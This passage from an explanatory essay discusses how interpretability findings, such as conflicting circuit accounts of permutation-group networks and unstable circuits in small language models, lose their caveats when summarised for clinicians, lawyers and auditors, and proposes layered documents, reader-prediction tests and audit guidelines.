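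Participants as a whole ranked the robot that gave numbers last and the one that gave plain English reasons first, although Ehsan and colleagues describe their result as unwarranted faith in numbers. The students ranked the robot that gave numbers more favorably than the other participants did on understandability, confidence and second chances, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked its intelligence.

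The experiment gives at least as much reason to worry about fluent text. The researchers generated the English reasons with a machine translation method designed to produce plausible explanations, as if a person had made the moves and described their thoughts. The software used the numbers to choose each move. Participants liked the English reasons best, though they were furthest from the computation, and liked the numbers least, though they came directly from it.

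No clinicians or lawyers took part, and nobody had to make a decision based on an explanation. Q-values come from inside the software, so they resemble probe scores more than SHAP values do, but a decent probe report would label its scores. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) also reports that there is only a limited general understanding of how readers' characteristics affect their reactions. The results are best read as a reason to test a document on its intended readers before relying on it.

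### Two accounts of one network

Outsiders have a harder problem when specialists disagree. In one case, two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of how the same kind of small neural network performs a simple mathematical task.

Five books on a shelf can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network is given two of these rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

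In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that matches the product. Stander and colleagues copied their setup exactly but found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in one very simple case. They concluded that the neurons check facts about the answer, such as whether book 1 ends up in place 5. Together, the 25 facts of this kind identify any order of five books.

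The two teams disagreed partly about what a correlation meant. Chughtai's team found that the network's outputs correlated with a quantity the matrix account predicts. Stander and colleagues found the same correlation but showed that a network counting how many facts two rearrangements share would also produce it.

Stander and colleagues then ran causal tests on 128 networks. Their account requires the internal values for the two inputs to cancel out, so reversing the sign of one set should ruin the network's accuracy, while reversing both should not harm it. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one set and stayed at 100% when they reversed both, which looked like strong support for the account.

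Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons, but that neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce an answer. In their own account, the network's score for a candidate answer $z$ to inputs $x$ and $y$ depends only on

$$x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$$

where $x^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $x$. If $z$ is correct, this expression leaves every book where it was. The score therefore depends only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer.

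To verify this, Wu and colleagues built an idealised version of each network that follows their account exactly. They then calculated how far the real network could differ from it. The real network must be right about a pair of inputs if

$$\text{idealised network's lead for the correct answer} > \text{largest possible difference between the networks}$$

The share of pairs that pass is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. A guarantee of at least 95% is good evidence for the explanation, because an explanation that misdescribed the network would differ from it too much to reach that level. Of 100 networks, 45 reached it. About half had a guarantee of zero, and inspection showed that many of those don't work as the explanation describes.

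Wu and colleagues also turned Stander and colleagues' explanation into a guarantee, which came to zero for every network. They don't treat this as a refutation, because the proof relied on pessimistic assumptions that may have been unnecessary.

They also repeated the causal tests by Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been working the way Stander and colleagues describe, and the results went in the same direction. A causal test can therefore show that a component matters without showing that the researchers have described it correctly. An expert witness who says "we intervened and the prediction held" should expect to be asked which rival explanations would have led to the same prediction.

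### How a limit disappears

Lan and colleagues use this case to argue for better auditing, and their retelling is itself an example of a lost caveat.

| Where | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Discussion section of Wu and colleagues | The authors claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined |
| Abstract of Wu and colleagues | The guarantee is 95% or more for 45% of the networks, and the work is a step towards unifying the earlier accounts |
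| Abstract and introduction of Lan and colleagues | A third study reconciled the two accounts and revealed that both were partially correct |
| An imaginary slide for a hospital board | "Researchers resolved the conflict" |

Each version fairly summarizes the one above it, but someone who saw only the slide would believe researchers fully understand these networks. Lan and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to inconsistent methods, although Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier experiment. A board could wrongly conclude that a standard procedure would have prevented the disagreement.

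A limit is safest in the same sentence as the result, where a summary is less likely to drop it. For example, "the explanation holds for about half of the networks tested" includes the limit and is only four words longer than "the explanation reconciles the two accounts".

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Further research may not always settle such disputes, because more than one explanation can fit. For example, an alarm might sound when exactly one of two medical tests is positive. It could check whether at least one test is positive and then rule out cases where both are. Or it could check separately for "first positive, second negative" and for the reverse. The alarm sounds for the same patients either way, but the steps are different.

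In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the XOR function. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. The team also tried two candidate algorithms, and each passed the causal tests with perfect scores in several different parts of the network.

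Two explanations often coexist because one is more detailed than the other or because they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues excluded these cases by holding constant the behaviour to be explained and the way of simplifying it, so the explanations they found conflicted.

Nobody can examine every circuit in a large language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples and searched for a circuit in each. In other runs they changed the wording of the prompts or the settings of the search. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

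$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 would score 50/150, or about 0.33. Small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits. The causal effect of a single connection also varied widely from one input to the next, even when calculated exactly. These models are small by current standards, so circuits in larger ones may be more or less stable. A reader shown one circuit diagram should still ask how much of it would reappear in a second search.

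The idea that several explanations can be right is hard to get across. Méloux and colleagues (2025) cite psychological research on people's preference for a single coherent account. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes experiments in which people preferred simple explanations to more complicated but more probable ones. It also cites a finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true.

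How much it matters that other explanations also fit depends on the reader. An engineer may accept any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of a change, a standard that Méloux and colleagues consider defensible. A lawyer who has to prove why a model refused a client also needs evidence against the other explanations.

### What an honest summary would contain

The following summary is invented. It concerns a model that ranks emergency patients with chest pain.

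> The model probably uses smoking history when it ranks patients. Suppressing the components we identified changed the ranking in 61 of 200 cases, compared with 9 of 200 for random components. We found this in three of the five copies of the model we trained. When we repeated the search on new samples of patients, the circuits shared about 40% of their connections, so our diagram shows one of several possible routes. Another team attributes the same effect to age, and no experiment has distinguished between the two explanations. Two cardiologists checked the case descriptions but not the method. We did not test whether smoking history makes the rankings better or worse for patients.

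The summary is longer than a headline, but each sentence prevents a particular mistake. The comparison with random components gives readers a baseline for the 61 cases, and "three of five" appears early so that it is less likely to be cut. The sentence about the cardiologists specifies which part of the work they checked. "Reviewed by two cardiologists" alone would suggest to a clinician that they had checked more.

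A hospital committee cannot decide whether smoking or age is the better explanation, but it can ask whether its own decision depends on the answer. If it would want the vendor to test the rankings on local patients either way, it can request the test before the specialists agree. If it planned to delete smoking history from the records to fix the model, it should wait until they do.

### Working and learning together

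The hearsay probe went wrong because nobody in the project understood both the labels and the law. If researchers and lawyers had labelled the first fifty passages together, the lawyers would probably have objected within minutes. A researcher who spends time on a ward would also soon learn what "denies" means in a clinical note.

Experts have already contributed to some projects. Three pathologists' outlines shaped the named features in the prostate-grading system, and an immunologist labelled features of the gene-expression models. These projects did not compare this work with work done separately, so their results don't show how many misreadings the experts prevented. A team could measure this by having two groups label the same features, one with an expert in the room and one without, and asking an independent expert to count the errors.

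One drawback of joint work is that a clinician who spends a year with an interpretability team will start to use "feature" as the team does, and may stop noticing that the word confuses colleagues. Someone who has never met the team should therefore read the final document before it goes out.

Courses that mix disciplines could give both sides practice before any patient or client depends on it. Northeastern University has such a course, and its researchers have also planned an interview study. The university's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes 15- to 30-minute interviews with interpretability researchers and researchers from other fields about how they use these techniques and what difficulties they have. The sheet contains no findings, so it is not yet evidence that any form of teaching works. Ehsan and colleagues' results suggest that a course should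 teach more than vocabulary, since most of their AI students could not interpret the Q-values even though they had studied the method that produced them.

Layered documents are an easier remedy. A clinician would see the conclusion and its main limit, an adviser could open the evidence, and a specialist could go on to the full method. The ventilator screen described earlier supports this indirectly, because nurses were content with its first level while physicians also wanted the second. But writers may move caveats down a layer to keep the top one short. Wu and colleagues put the limit on their explanation in the discussion section, where a busy reader would not have looked.

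### Asking readers to predict

Readers' ratings of how well they understand a document are unreliable, as shown by the data scientists who could not define the axis on their charts. A better test is to ask readers what the model will do in new cases and what the finding does not show, with a separate question for each kind of misreading.

| Misreading | Question for the reader | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
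| A technical word taken in its ordinary sense | Could the "deception" feature be active on an accurate report of a fraud trial? | Yes, if it responds to the topic |
| A correlation read as a cause | A probe can read ethnic origin from the activations. Would removing that information change the decision? | Unknown without a causal test |
| A number trusted because it is a number | Does a probe score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of an error? | Only if the probe is calibrated for these documents |
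| A lost caveat | In how many of the networks did the explanation hold? | About half |

The choice of test cases affects how well readers can score without using the document. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) reports that people expect an AI system to be mostly correct, and that they find explanations more helpful when it is wrong. A cardiologist who ignores the document and always predicts that the model will give the right diagnosis will score 90% if the model is right about 90% of patients, but only 50% if it is wrong in half of the test cases. A control group should also answer the questions without seeing the document, because some answers are easy to guess.

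A high score does not guarantee better care, because predicting a model's output is a different task from treating a patient. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns in its title against relying on such substitutes. The test is most useful for finding documents that fail. If most readers think a probe has shown what a model uses, the writer should revise the text before anyone acts on it.

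Researchers can take a similar test. Before training the hearsay probe, they could have classified twenty borderline statements and compared their answers with a lawyer's. If many of the answers had differed, they would have known to get help with the labels.

### Guidelines for auditors

A hospital could rely less on its own understanding of a finding if independent specialists had audited it. Guidelines of the kind that Lan and colleagues called for in 2026 would support such audits. The group cited two precedents, GRADE's ratings of certainty in medicine and MIAME's reporting rules in biology. Ratings like GRADE's would probably help outsiders more, because many doctors already know what "low certainty" means, whereas a doctor may be unable to understand even a complete report of an interpretability experiment.

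Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where anyone could suggest a guideline and support it with experiments, including failed replications and partial results that don't fit in a paper. Other researchers would argue for or against it, and professional auditors could draw on the discussion when they choose their standards. Lan and colleagues also propose software that traces each claim back to its evidence and assumptions. If an assumption later proved false, the software would warn people following the claim. Readers who saw the word "reconciled" could have followed such a link back to "about half of the networks".

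The plan depends on researchers giving their time to work that brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues suggest encouraging them with public profiles and credit for partial contributions, but acknowledge that they don't yet have the users the platform would need. Their sample guidelines concern the interpretability method, so an auditor could follow all of them and still approve the hearsay probe. A hospital or law firm would need someone from its own field on the audit.

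The main objection to a checklist is that it can give false assurance, because readers may stop asking questions once a study has passed. Lan and colleagues raise this objection too. They want the guidelines to be minimal, to count as only one part of a judgement, and to be shown trustworthy through testing before anyone adopts them.

The dispute over the rearrangement networks suggests that the danger is real. Stander and colleagues ran causal tests, used 128 networks and covered every possible input, so their study would have satisfied most of the sample guidelines. One guideline is to repeat the analysis on random networks or scrambled labels, but a random network's failure would have revealed little because it cannot do the task at all. The weakness became clear only when Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit. Auditors could now add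 that test to a checklist, but they would still miss problems that nobody has found yet.
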